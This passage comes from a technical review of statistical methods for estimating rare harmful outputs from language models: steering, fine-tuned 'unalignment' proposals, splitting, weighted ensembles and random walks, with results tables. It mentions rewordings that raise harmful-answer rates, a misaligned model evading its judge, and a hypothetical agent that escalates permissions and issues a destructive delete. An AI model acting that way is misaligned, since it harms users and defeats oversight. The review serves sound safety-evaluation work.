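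Choosing the highest of 25 uncertain estimates tends to exaggerate the risk, because that estimate may be high partly by chance. Angell and colleagues therefore tested the riskiest rewordings with naive Monte Carlo, using 100 answers each for a subset of 100 requests. Rewording raised the share of requests with at least one harmful answer from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. These results confirm that wording has a large effect and that the estimates can identify risky versions, but they don't check the very small estimates for the original wordings.

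A tester could use these estimates to predict the risk from queries that users have not yet sent. Let F(τ) be the fraction of test queries with an estimated μ of τ or less. If n new queries come independently from the same distribution, the chance that at least one has a μ above τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

For example, if one query in 2,300 exceeds τ, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries does so is about 35%.

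Angell and colleagues tried this by randomly assigning 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to a test set and treating the other 70% as future queries. The predictions were close to the observed results. But each request had 25 versions, so nearly every request would have had versions in both sets. The experiment therefore tested predictions for new wordings of familiar requests, and the risk might be very different for new requests.

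The formula also cannot predict risks above the highest value in the test set. If none of 2,300 test queries exceeds τ, the formula gives a probability of zero for any number of new queries. By the rule of three, the true fraction could still be as high as 1.3 in 1,000, and the chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries exceeds τ would then be about 73%. The method of Jones and colleagues instead extrapolates beyond the test set.

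### A test by other researchers

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) tested their own version of the steering method while developing an alternative. They used 1,024 answers per estimate and repeated each estimate five times. The table shows three categories of StrongREJECT requests for Llama-3.1-8B. The last column gives the typical error of naive Monte Carlo with the same total number of answers.

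| Category | Harmful answers, original model | Harmful answers, steered proposal | Error of the average estimate | Typical naive error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.34% | 31% | 9% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 1.88% | 44% | 7% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.39% | 129% | 28% |

The steered proposal produced harmful answers less often than the original model in two of the three categories, so it was very unlikely to help. Liu and colleagues may not have reproduced the method well. These failures were also fairly common, and importance sampling helps less when failures are common. Still, the result shows that steering with unsuitable settings can be worse than ordinary sampling.

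A second test used a very small model that writes children's stories, where the failure was a toxic story, with a probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. With steering, 45% of the sampled stories were toxic. Yet over 40 repetitions with 14,336 samples each, the estimates had a standard deviation of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, whereas naive Monte Carlo with the same number of samples would have had one of 2.9 × 10⁻⁵. The steered model covered the toxic stories unevenly, which cancelled out the benefit of producing them thousands of times more often.

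Liu and colleagues also tested what happens when the definition of harm changes after sampling. They lowered the score at which a story counted as toxic, so that more stories qualified, and reused the samples from the steered model. The estimates had been accurate to about 3% under the original definition, but were 20%, 36% and 58% too low under three progressively wider ones. The steered model had concentrated on stories that met the original definition. If a developer broadens a safety policy, the tester may therefore need to retune the steered model and draw new samples.

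Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, also found importance sampling less accurate than their own method, but their proposal distribution came from a model with its refusal direction fully removed rather than one tuned in a pilot.

### Access, judges and choice of queries

Steering requires access to the model's internal activations, which developers have for their own models but outside testers often do not. Angell and colleagues suggest looking for proposals that need only the ability to write the beginning of the model's answer and access to its next-token probabilities.

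They also acknowledge that language-model judges make mistakes, and that a capable misaligned model could produce harm that the judge misses. Importance sampling does not correct these errors, because it estimates how often the judge would flag the original model's answers. If the judge wrongly flags one ordinary answer in 100,000, an accurate estimate will be at least 10⁻⁵ even if the model is perfectly safe. Small samples from a steered model may fail to reveal this problem, because they contain few of the ordinary refusals on which the judge makes these mistakes. People can check the heavily weighted failures, but this won't find harmful answers that the judge passed as safe.

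Another limit is that the estimates describe only the fixed sets of requests and questions chosen for the tests. Angell and colleagues suggest building a model of ordinary users to learn how often failures would occur in practice. They also tested only single answers from models that don't reason at length first, though they give formulas for reasoning models and conversations. For a reasoning model, the weight must cover the reasoning as well as the answer, even if the judge reads only the answer, so it is a product of ratios over many more tokens.

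## Language models: a proposal trained by changing the model's weights

Tuning a steered model requires examples of the failure, but Yang and colleagues designed Iterative Unalignment to work without any. Its proposal is a copy of the tested model with slightly altered parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. (Parameters are also called weights, but they are different from importance weights.) As in the steering tests, the prompt is fixed and each run is one output.

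An altered copy is still a complete language model, so the tester can calculate importance weights as with a steered model. The copy also gives every token a probability above zero, so the support condition holds. Yang and colleagues use LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller set of numbers that modify the model's calculations. Altering every parameter worked about as well in early trials but required more computation.

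Yang and colleagues think this way of building a proposal is new, although parts of it have precedents. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) describes experiments in making a model's text include a chosen word. The rarest word tested had an original frequency of 6 × 10⁻⁵. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025), Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues trained one language model to produce the outputs that another should avoid, then used those outputs to make the second model safer. Both projects aimed to change what a model writes, whereas Iterative Unalignment measures how often the unchanged model fails.

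### Why a yes-or-no test gives no direction

Training improves a model through many small changes to its parameters, and each change requires some evidence about which direction is better. If μ = 10⁻⁸, a batch of 128 outputs has about one chance in 780,000 of containing a failure. Without a failure, every output is scored the same, so the batch provides no evidence about which change would make failures more common. Zhao and colleagues suspect this problem explains why a strict threshold for bad outputs worked worse than a graded target in their limited tests.

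As in the simulated systems, the perfect guide would be the probability of eventual failure from each point, but calculating it for a language model requires summing over all possible continuations.

Iterative Unalignment instead trains on a surrogate, a separate quantity that tends to rise as failures become more likely. In the main tests, a "failure" was the appearance of one chosen token v anywhere in an output of L tokens. The surrogate was the average logarithm of that token's probability under the proposal q:

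S = (1/L) Σ ln q(v | output so far), summed over the L positions.

A language model calculates a probability for v at every position, even when it chooses another token, so an output that never contains v can still be used to calculate which parameter changes would make v more likely. Early progress also registers in S because of the logarithm: raising the probability from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ adds as much to S as raising it from 0.01 to 0.1.

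The surrogate must be differentiable, so that the tester can calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect it. The judge's yes-or-no verdict doesn't have to be differentiable, and it still defines a failure in the final estimate. A poor surrogate makes that estimate less precise but doesn't change the quantity being estimated.

### Recall matters more than precision

A surrogate has high recall if it gives high scores to all the ways of failing, and high precision if it gives high scores to little else. Yang and colleagues argue that only recall is essential. In their example, an agent gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. A surrogate for the whole sequence may be hard to construct, but one could reward just the delete command, because this failure can't happen without it.

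Suppose the agent issues the command once in a million runs and has the necessary permissions in a tenth of those runs, so μ = 10⁻⁷. A proposal that makes the command appear in half of all runs, and changes nothing else, fails in 5% of runs, and each failure has a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁶. Most of the delete commands do no damage and add nothing to the estimate, but about 1,900 runs still give a 10% error. Naive Monte Carlo would need a billion runs for the same error.

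Now suppose that the surrogate ignores deletions made through a script, and that these account for a fifth of the failures. If the proposal leaves them about as rare as in deployment, 1,900 runs will almost certainly contain none. The estimate will then be too low, at about 8 × 10⁻⁸, with a small calculated error, as happens when a pilot misses a failure mode.

In a preliminary test of such mismatches, Yang and colleagues trained one proposal to produce the token "connect" and used it to estimate the probabilities of five events. The error was lowest when the event was the appearance of "connect" alone. It grew when other tokens also counted as failures, which lowers recall, and when the event required more tokens in addition to "connect", which lowers precision. The test covered only five simple events and one proposal, so it can't show how quickly accuracy would decline for a complicated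 failure.

### Limiting concentration with reverse KL

A proposal trained only to raise the surrogate may learn to insert the chosen token in ways the original model hardly ever would. Failures then become common, but the proposal too rarely samples the kinds that are most likely under the original model. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) gives a similar warning about fine-tuned proposals in general.

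The variance formula suggests penalising χ², but χ² depends most on failures that the proposal seldom produces, and a small batch usually misses these. Iterative Unalignment therefore penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the proposal to the original model, known as the reverse KL:

R = Σ q(token) ln[q(token)/p(token)], summed over the whole vocabulary at every position.

This sum depends mostly on tokens that the proposal often chooses, so a small batch is enough to estimate it well. It also uses the probabilities of all the tokens the proposal could have chosen at each position, which gives far more information than the chosen tokens alone.

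Reverse KL is easier to measure than χ² but much less sensitive to a missing failure mode. In the earlier example, two modes, A and B, are equally likely, and the proposal fails in 10% of runs. If B makes up 1% of the sampled failures, the reverse KL between the proposal's failures and the original model's is 0.64. If B makes up one in 100,000, it is 0.69. The number of runs needed for a 10% error rises from about 25,000 to 25 million, while the reverse KL penalty barely changes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty can't recover modes the surrogate systematically misses.

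Zhao and colleagues used the opposite direction, forward KL, so that their proposal would cover as many kinds of bad output as possible. Forward KL averages over the distribution that the proposal should match, so it becomes very large if the proposal gives almost no probability to part of that distribution. When Yang and colleagues calculated forward KL from ordinary outputs of the original model, it did not prevent concentration, because those outputs contained almost no failures. A token-by-token version, calculated on the proposal's own outputs, did about as well as reverse KL in a test with profanity, with pooled estimates of 94% and 98% of the true value.

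They also tried penalising only the outputs that failed, but this worked worse because early batches had no failures and therefore no penalty. The final method penalises every output.

### Adjusting the strength of the penalty

Each training step adjusts the model's weights to increase the average of S − λR, where λ sets the strength of the penalty R. If λ is too small, the proposal concentrates on a few kinds of failure and the estimates are usually far too low. If λ is too large, failures remain so rare that many batches contain none.

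The algorithm adjusts λ using the effective sample size divided by the number of outputs. Until failures make up 10% of a batch, it calculates this ratio from all the outputs, and after that only from the failures. The rule is

new λ = λ × exp[0.01 × (target ratio − measured ratio)],

so very uneven weights strengthen the penalty and even ones relax it. In the main tests, λ started at 10 and could not fall below 0.1. The target ratio was 0.005 in the first phase and 0.1 in the second.

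With these settings, the rule mainly relaxes a strong initial penalty gradually and can barely strengthen it. The ratio for a batch of 128 can't be lower than 1/128, or about 0.008, which is above the first target, so λ can only fall in the first phase. In the second phase, λ can rise, but by less than 0.1% per step.

The full procedure has six steps:

1. Make a copy of the model and set the initial penalty.
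2. Draw 128 outputs from the copy.
3. Calculate their importance weights and check which outputs are failures.
4. Change the copy's parameters slightly to increase the average of S − λR for these outputs.
5. Adjust λ, then return to step 2, until the copy has had 300 rounds of training.
6. Freeze the copy, draw fresh outputs from it and average their weighted results to estimate μ.

The first five steps are a pilot stage of 38,400 outputs, none of which enter the estimate.

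### Events with known probabilities

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events, using GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a version of Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Every GPT-2 output continued the words "Once upon a time", and every Gemma-2 output answered a request for a story. The events were of three kinds:

- 246 required a single token to appear in an output of 10, 30 or 50 tokens;
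- 10 required three tokens, either in a set order or in any order;
- 63 required a simple profanity classifier, which adds up a score for each token, to give a result above some threshold.

Checking estimates as low as 10⁻⁹ requires accurate reference values. For single tokens, Yang and colleagues computed these from the original model's next-token probabilities. For each ordinary output, they added up the target token's probability at every position until it first appeared. The average of this sum is exactly μ, because each term is the chance that the token first appears at that position. An output contributes to the estimate even if it never contains the token, and the same output can be used for every token in the vocabulary.

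With 1,024,000 outputs per setting, the reference value for a GPT-2 event with μ = 4.0 × 10⁻⁹ had a relative error of 0.74%. A plain count of that many outputs would probably have found no cases. The references for three-token events had relative errors of up to 9%. The profanity references required counting actual cases, and the errors for the rarest events were 15% to 18% with 10-token outputs.

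### Measuring error in orders of magnitude

A common measure of accuracy, the mean squared relative error, can be misleading for rare events. An estimate 100 times too high has a squared relative error of 9,801, but one that is too low has an error of at most 1. At μ = 10⁻⁸, a method that always returned zero would have a mean squared relative error of 1, compared with 100,000 for naive Monte Carlo with 1,000 runs. In the experiments, the estimates for one token with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰ were the worst of all those compared, and mostly too low, yet they showed the largest improvement over naive Monte Carlo by this measure.

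Yang and colleagues instead use the quantile log error, which is the 95th percentile of

|log₁₀(μ̂/μ)|

over repeated estimates. A value of 1 means that 95% of the estimates are within a factor of ten of the true probability. An estimate of zero counts as an infinite error.

This measure doesn't depend on how bad the worst 5% of estimates are, whereas the loss Parulekar and Liu propose would include them in the average. A factor of ten is also a loose target. Naive Monte Carlo meets it with about 3/μ runs, because that many runs have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure, by the rule of three, and a single failure gives an estimate of μ/3.

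### Results for single tokens

The table compares the number of outputs and the computing time needed to reach a quantile log error of 1. Each row gives the geometric mean over ten events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. The Gemma-2 times are calculated from published compute figures for training and sampling.

| Model | Tokens per output | Outputs, Iterative Unalignment | Outputs, naive | Time, training included | Time, naive |
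|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 10 | 349 | 8.73 × 10⁷ | 4 minutes | 4.7 days |
| GPT-2 Small | 30 | 255 | 7.73 × 10⁷ | 11 minutes | 12 days |
| GPT-2 Small | 50 | 1,103 | 9.24 × 10⁷ | 37 minutes | 25 days |
| Gemma-2 | 10 | 1,445 | 1.35 × 10⁸ | at least 47 minutes | 78 days |

For 50-token outputs, the method needed about 84,000 times fewer outputs after training. Including training, it was about 950 times faster. For all three GPT-2 lengths, the gain stayed above 800-fold even when estimates had to be within a factor of about three. Stricter targets, such as the 10% error used elsewhere as a standard, would have taken too much computation to check. The 50-token average also covers events that differed widely. One that needed 1,103 outputs would take about 18 minutes including training, so some of the ten must have needed far more.

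Estimates from a small sample are rough. With 128 outputs sampled after training, the average quantile log error for the 60 GPT-2 events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷ was 1.17, or a factor of about 15. Yang and colleagues measured this error across repeated samples from the same trained proposal, so it doesn't include the risk that retraining could produce a proposal with different gaps.

Two restricted versions of the method kept the surrogate and the penalty but changed less of the model. One added a trained vector to the activations, much as steering does, and the other changed only the final token scores. Both gave smaller gains than the full method on 50-token outputs, so the added flexibility of changing the weights seems to help. The experiments did not include the steering method of Angell and colleagues because it needs examples of the failure.

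The cross-entropy method did badly even with the same LoRA parameters and the surrogate as its score. After 300 rounds, an event with a probability of 6 × 10⁻⁴ was only 1.6 times as common as in the original model. The method makes its highest-scoring outputs more likely, but those outputs might not contain the chosen token. Iterative Unalignment can raise that token's probability directly.

### When training costs more than it saves

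Liu and colleagues note that methods of this kind usually have to learn a proposal before estimating anything. For 10-token outputs from GPT-2, training the proposal took 213 seconds, while generating an ordinary output took 0.0046 seconds. The tester could draw about 46,000 ordinary outputs in the time needed for training. Estimating a probability μ to within a factor of ten takes 3/μ runs, so that many outputs would be enough for any probability above roughly 6.5 × 10⁻⁵.

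The three-token events show this limit clearly. Gains below 1 in the last column mean that naive Monte Carlo was faster.

| Tokens required | μ | Outputs, naive | Outputs, Iterative Unalignment | Gain in outputs | Gain in time, training included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the, was, and (in order) | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | 12 | 0.017 |
| the, was, people (in order) | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 28,999 | 256 | 113 | 0.42 |
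| a, the, king (in order) | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 99,215 | 256 | 388 | 1.4 |
| the, was, village (in order) | 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 521,040 | 512 | 1,020 | 7.6 |
| the, was, connect (in order) | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 2,090 | 35 |
| the, was, and (any order) | 6.6 × 10⁻³ | 455 | 256 | 1.8 | 0.007 |
| the, was, people (any order) | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 5,927 | 384 | 15 | 0.09 |
| a, the, king (any order) | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 15,118 | 384 | 39 | 0.23 |
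| the, was, village (any order) | 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 37,162 | 640 | 58 | 0.56 |
| the, was, connect (any order) | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 804,821 | 4,096 | 196 | 11 |

The method reduced the number of outputs for all ten events but saved time on only four. For the most common event, it took nearly 150 times as long as naive Monte Carlo. Events that allow any order were also harder than expected from their rarity, because the proposal has to cover six orders.

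At this level of accuracy, none of the profanity events was rare enough to justify training a proposal. The rarest had a probability of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ on Gemma-2, where naive Monte Carlo needed 47,311 outputs and the trained proposal needed 384. Drawing the 47,311 outputs would take about 40 minutes, but training alone would take 45.

If estimates had to be more accurate, training a proposal would be worthwhile for more common events too, provided the importance weights don't vary too widely, because training takes a fixed amount of compute. But each proposal in these tests was used for only one event and one prompt, whereas Angell and colleagues selected one steering setting for all their requests. A tester who wanted separate estimates for hundreds of prompts would have to train a proposal for each, or find out whether one proposal can work for several.

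### From tokens to real failures

Yang and colleagues chose token events because they could verify the answers, but the next-token probabilities that make verification possible also provide an easier way to estimate μ. Based on the published error of the reference value, adding up these probabilities would give a 10% error for the rarest 50-token GPT-2 event with about 5,600 ordinary outputs, which would take around two minutes and no training. The tests show that Iterative Unalignment can estimate probabilities near 10⁻⁹ from a yes-or-no verdict, but a tester interested in single tokens wouldn't need it.

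The surrogates were also unusually informative, because Yang and colleagues deliberately chose them that way to study how well the proposal learns. When a single token defines the event, the surrogate includes that token's probability. No single token defines a harmful answer, so a surrogate could instead reward openings that agree to help. But it might miss answers that begin with a refusal and then comply, and the estimate would usually be too low.

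Yang and colleagues tested the method only on outputs of at most 50 tokens, so it is unclear how well it controls importance weights over longer ones. The average number of outputs needed rose from 255 at 30 tokens to 1,103 at 50, although the events differed between the two lengths. Gemma-2 needed about four times as many outputs as GPT-2 at the same length, perhaps partly because its vocabulary has 256,000 tokens. Larger models or longer outputs could not easily be tested, because measuring the spread of estimates for hundreds of events already required about 25 million model calculations on batches of 128 outputs.

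Yang and colleagues also publish some failures with large importance weights. One example, for the event requiring "the", "was" and "village" in any order, is "Once upon a time, the village was fooling itself." A large weight means that the proposal's probability of producing the output, relative to the original model's, is lower than for other failures. Reading these outputs can reveal ways of failing that the proposal covers poorly, but only those it has produced at least once.

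## Estimating rare outputs without training a proposal

In splitting, the original system produces every step, and the tester decides only how many times to continue from each point that a run has reached. A trained or steered proposal instead changes how the system behaves, and the tester then corrects for the change. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou and Guyader, 2014) dates the idea of splitting to the 1950s, when researchers used it to study particle transmission and the shapes of polymer molecules.

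Suppose a failure has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and every failing run must pass six thresholds in order. One run in ten passes the first, one in ten of those passes the second, and so on. Passing the sixth counts as a failure. The tester:

1. starts 1,000 runs and continues each one until it passes the first threshold or ends;
2. drops the 900 or so that ended, and makes ten copies of each of the 100 survivors, exactly as it stood at the threshold;
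3. continues the 1,000 copies independently towards the next threshold, and repeats the process up to the sixth.

About 100 of the last 1,000 copies fail, and the estimate is the product of the six observed fractions, 0.1⁶ = 10⁻⁶. Naive Monte Carlo would need 100 million runs to produce as many failures.

Adding up the weights of the failed runs gives the same answer. Each run starts with a weight of 1/1,000, and each copy gets a tenth of its parent's weight. After five rounds of copying, each run has a weight of 10⁻⁸, so 100 failures add up to 10⁻⁶. Copying doesn't bias the result. If an unfinished run has weight w and a chance v of failing, its expected contribution is wv, and its ten copies contribute 10 × (w/10) × v, which is also wv. The dropped runs ended without failing, so they contribute nothing.

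Each of the six observed fractions has a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. Together they give a relative error of about 23%, assuming that all runs at a threshold have the same chance of reaching the next. A hundred independent failures would give an error of only 10%, but the hundred failures here share ancestors. Naive Monte Carlo would still need about 18 million runs to match the 23% error.

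Cérou and Guyader note that, for a given number of thresholds, the variance is lowest when all steps are equally difficult. If five of the six steps had a probability of 1/4 and the last about 1/1,000, the error would rise to about 100%, because only about one copy would pass the last threshold. Testers seldom know beforehand where to put the thresholds, so adaptive multilevel splitting sets each one during the test, as GA-AMLS did with its 40% rule. Cérou and Guyader prove that in large samples the adaptive method is as precise as placing the thresholds optimally in advance.

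*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2019), by Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, was an early application to neural networks. According to Yang and colleagues, the paper used adaptive multilevel splitting to estimate how often a computer vision network would violate a safety threshold.

### Copying unfinished outputs

An unfinished answer from a language model has no obvious threshold to pass, and one that looks harmless may still turn harmful. The tester therefore can't simply drop the unpromising ones. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, the paper that also tested steering, Liu and colleagues use a form of splitting that passes on the weight of whatever it drops. Chemists developed the method for simulating proteins. It works as follows:

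1. Start N empty outputs, each with a weight of 1/N.
2. Let the original model add a few tokens to each.
3. Sort the unfinished outputs into groups that seem to have similar prospects of failing.
4. Give each group about N divided by the number of groups. Fill these places by drawing from the group's current members at random, in proportion to their weights, and share the group's total weight equally among them.
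5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the outputs are nearly complete, let the model finish them, and add up the weights of those that fail.

An output can be drawn several times in step 4 or not at all, but its expected total weight after the step equals its weight before it. The estimate is therefore unbiased no matter how the tester forms the groups.

For example, suppose that 990 of 1,000 unfinished answers read like refusals and 10 have begun to comply. Each compliant answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in a failure and the refusals have none, so μ = 10⁻⁵. If the two groups get equal shares of the 1,000 places, the 10 compliant answers become 500, each with a weight of 0.01/500 = 2 × 10⁻⁵, and the expected number of failures rises from 0.01 to 0.5. The danger comes from the refusals, which now have a weight of about 0.002 each. If one did end in a failure, it would add about 200 times μ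 to the estimate.

Ideally, each group would contain outputs with the same chance of eventually failing, but that chance is unknown. The judge's score is a poor substitute early on because it measures how harmful the text already is, and the first few words are seldom informative. Liu and colleagues therefore begin with the model's activations, which earlier research had found to contain early signs of whether an answer will be unsafe. They average the activations over the tokens written so far and group similar averages with k-means, a standard clustering method that needs no labelled examples. At a later checkpoint, they switch to grouping by the judge's score.

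The activations therefore only separate different kinds of output and don't indicate which are dangerous. The equal shares move effort towards unusual outputs, which may or may not be the ones that lead to failure.

### How this differs from a bandit

The bandit algorithm of Neufeld and colleagues looks for the best single estimator, whereas the weighted ensemble divides its budget among groups that all contribute to μ. It is closer to dividing runs among task types. In the variance formula that Liu and colleagues derive, each checkpoint contributes

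Σ π²(U + V)/α, summed over the groups.

Here π is a group's probability under the original model and α is the group's share of the outputs. U is the variance that the next stretch of text adds to the chance of failure, and V is how much that chance already varies within the group. The formula has the same form as M in the four-type example, so the best α is proportional to π√(U + V).

A bandit algorithm such as MC-UCB would estimate these quantities from results and keep testing the groups with the most uncertain estimates. The weighted ensemble in these experiments uses equal shares throughout and carries nothing over from earlier outputs. Its advantage over a bandit, which needs finished runs, is that it can shift effort partway through an output, before any run has failed.

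### Gains over ordinary sampling

Liu and colleagues tested the method on the same toxic-story event used for steering (μ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁵), again with 14,336 stories per estimate. The gain in the last column is the number of ordinary stories that would give the same variance, divided by 14,336.

| Grouping of unfinished stories | Estimates of zero | Standard deviation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 activations, all tokens, then score | 2.9% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.16 |
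| Layers 3 and 4, last token, then score | 5.9% | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.02 |
| Layer 3, last token, then score | 8.8% | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.01 |
| Score only | 5.9% | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.38 |
| Random groups | 91.2% | 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.18 |

With the best grouping, 77% of the final stories were toxic, about 60,000 times the natural rate, yet the variance only halved. The stories' weights gave an effective sample size of about 750, which would normally correspond to an error of 4%, but the actual standard deviation was about 160% of μ. Effective sample size doesn't account for shared ancestry, and many of these stories probably grew from the same few beginnings.

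Even the gain of 2.16 may be partly luck, because Liu and colleagues selected these groupings from a larger set they had tried. They also report that the average of the best method's estimates was within 4% of the reference value, compared with 35% for steering. This comparison is weak evidence because, with 40 repetitions, chance alone would give the steering average an error of about 47%, and the reference value is based on about 13 toxic stories.

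On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the average estimates were off by 14% for disinformation, 16% for hate and harassment, and 26% for illegal goods. These errors were smaller than steering's in the same tests, but naive Monte Carlo with the same number of answers would typically do better on the first two categories and about as well on the third. The method raised the share of harmful answers only from 2.6% to 2.9% for disinformation, and lowered it for hate and harassment.

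One possible reason is that the opening words largely determine whether a model refuses. Suppose a model begins with "Sure" once in a million answers and always complies after that. The tester can copy such an answer only after the model has produced one, so splitting doesn't reduce the number of samples needed. Splitting works best when a failure takes several moderately unlikely steps, as in the example with six thresholds. A steered or retrained model can begin with "Sure" more often.

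The weighted ensemble did much better than steering when the definition of a toxic story changed after sampling. With layer 4 activations, its estimates stayed within 3% of the reference values under all the wider definitions. The original model generates all of the ensemble's text, so the sample still includes kinds of stories that the first definition excluded.

### Editing finished outputs

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, also leave the model unchanged, but they start from a complete output and edit it repeatedly. Their method is a random walk like the one in MHIS, except that it moves through outputs instead of inputs. Each step has three parts:

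1. Pick a random position in the current output and delete everything after it.
2. Let the original model write a new ending, and score the result.
3. Accept the new version with probability min(1, exp[b × (new score − old score)]), and otherwise keep the old one.

The constant b sets how strongly the walk favours high scores. With b = 0.5, the walk always accepts an output with a higher score, and accepts one scoring two points lower 37% of the time. In the long run, it visits each output y in proportion to p(y) × exp[b × S(y)], where p(y) is the model's probability of producing y and S(y) is the score. The model's probabilities cancel from the acceptance rule because the model also writes the new endings, so the tester needs only the model's text, not its token probabilities or activations.

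One value of b isn't enough. A weak bias seldom reaches the rarest outputs, and a strong one says little about how those outputs compare with ordinary ones. Dorman and colleagues use a series of values, so that each biased distribution overlaps with the next, and combine all the samples with the balance heuristic. If a fraction c of the samples comes from each value of b, an output's weight is

1/Σ (c/Z) exp[b × S(y)], summed over the values of b.

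Z is the constant that makes each biased distribution add up to 1. It equals the average of exp[b × S] over ordinary outputs, which the tester can estimate with these same weights. The weights and the Z values depend on each other, so a program solves for all of them together. Chemists call this procedure the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio. Dorman and colleagues also include 200,000 ordinary outputs, for which b = 0 and Z = 1. These make up about 3% of the total and serve as a defensive component that caps every weight at about 35.

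They applied the method to a story model with 8 million parameters to estimate how often it writes text that is very hard to read. They scored the text with a standard readability index based on word and sentence length. They used ten increasing values of b in each direction, with 40,000 steps per value in each walk. They discarded the first tenth of the steps at each value, and all samples from any value where parallel walks differed too much.

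With the same number of generated tokens, ordinary sampling produced 4.2 million stories but no examples of many of the extreme scores. The combined samples covered the whole range and gave estimates for probabilities orders of magnitude below what ordinary sampling could reach. Dorman and colleagues had no independent reference values for these extremes. When they compared results from half of the steps with those from all of them, some of the extreme estimates changed by nearly their own size, so they consider these estimates reliable only to about an order of magnitude.

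The walks also produced examples to study. Many of the stories that were hardest to read repeated a syllable dozens of times, such as "rururu", and the model gave this text a surprisingly high probability. Developers could therefore check for repeated tokens as an early warning that takes little computation. But strongly biased walks often got stuck on such stories, because almost any new ending scored lower. The beginning of a story is especially hard to change, because only about one edit in 20 to a 100-token story changes any of the first five tokens, and that edit also discards nearly everything that made the score high.

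### A comparison by a competing team

Yang and colleagues compared the method with their own Iterative Unalignment on five GPT-2 events, each requiring a chosen token to appear in a ten-token output. The walks used Iterative Unalignment's surrogate, the token's average log-probability, as their score. They evaluated 128,000 outputs for each event, and the last column shows how many occurrences to expect in that many ordinary outputs.

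| Token | μ | Iterative Unalignment | Random walks | Expected in ordinary outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mere | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 79 |
| atten | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 |
| iminary | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 0.2 |
| sembly | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 0.02 |
| soDeliveryDate | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 0.002 |

The walks never produced any of the three tokens with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵. Yang and colleagues conclude that changing one ending at a time rarely finds isolated failures, and that the standard check for disagreement between walks doesn't reveal the problem.

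This test comes from a paper on a competing method, and it used the same ten values of b for every event without tuning them. The walks made "mere" only 1.7 times as common as in ordinary outputs and "atten" about six times as common, so the bias had little effect even where the method worked. Stronger biases might have found the rarer tokens, or the walks might have got stuck.

Yang and colleagues gave the walks 1.38 times the computing time their own method needed for training and 128 outputs. But no whole number of hits in 128 outputs gives the 62.0% hit rate they report for "mere", so their estimates seem to come from a larger sample. A larger sample wouldn't explain the zeros, but it would make the two columns of estimates less comparable.

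### When to do without a proposal

These methods are useful when failures are too common to justify training a proposal, or when the definition of failure may change. They also avoid the enormous importance weights that long outputs from a steered or retrained model can have. Liu and colleagues' best groupings require access to activations. A tester without that access can group by the judge's score or use random walks.

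The method's success then depends on the progress score. A judge that returns only yes or no can't guide the random walks or the training of a proposal. Dorman and colleagues suggest using a graded score instead, such as the number of words associated with unsafe text. Like a surrogate, this score needs to cover every way of failing.

Splitting with a poor score can be worse than using no score, as the gains of 0.38 and 0.18 show. The tester discards varied outputs to make room for copies of a few, which does not help if the copies are no more likely to fail. Yang and colleagues had this problem even with a score designed for the purpose. They sampled two tokens ahead from each unfinished output and copied the outputs in which the chosen token was becoming more likely. Over ten events with probabilities between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹, the method averaged 0.87 times the efficiency of naive Monte Carlo,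 because repeated copying left too few distinct beginnings.

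## Applying the two-stage scheme to AI agents

The language-model tests described so far covered single outputs, but an agent's run can include dozens of model calls, tool results and user messages. Yang and colleagues say agents motivated their work, and Angell and colleagues leave them to future work, but neither team tested one. Two-stage estimation with bandit allocation therefore remains a proposal for agents that use live tools, although recent experiments have tested several of its parts.

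Some studies of agents have other aims. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) measures how soon an attacker gets a multi-turn agent to help with an illicit task, given a limited number of strategies and a limited number of turns for each. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) tracks an agent's safety state at each step of a workflow and uses sampled estimates to keep the risk of the worst outcomes within a budget.

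### The closest test so far

Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, combined a pilot, allocation by variance, a defensive share and fresh samples in one procedure. They tested it on workflows in which a language model answers a question and then reviews its own answer up to nine times. Because each review prompt contains only the question, the latest answer, the model's stated confidence and an instruction, the tester can start from any review prompt without first running the steps that lead to it. One set of workflows had 91 such starting points, and each served as an arm.

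They estimated the average score in the worst 10% of runs, rather than a failure probability. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Sample every arm equally often in a pilot.
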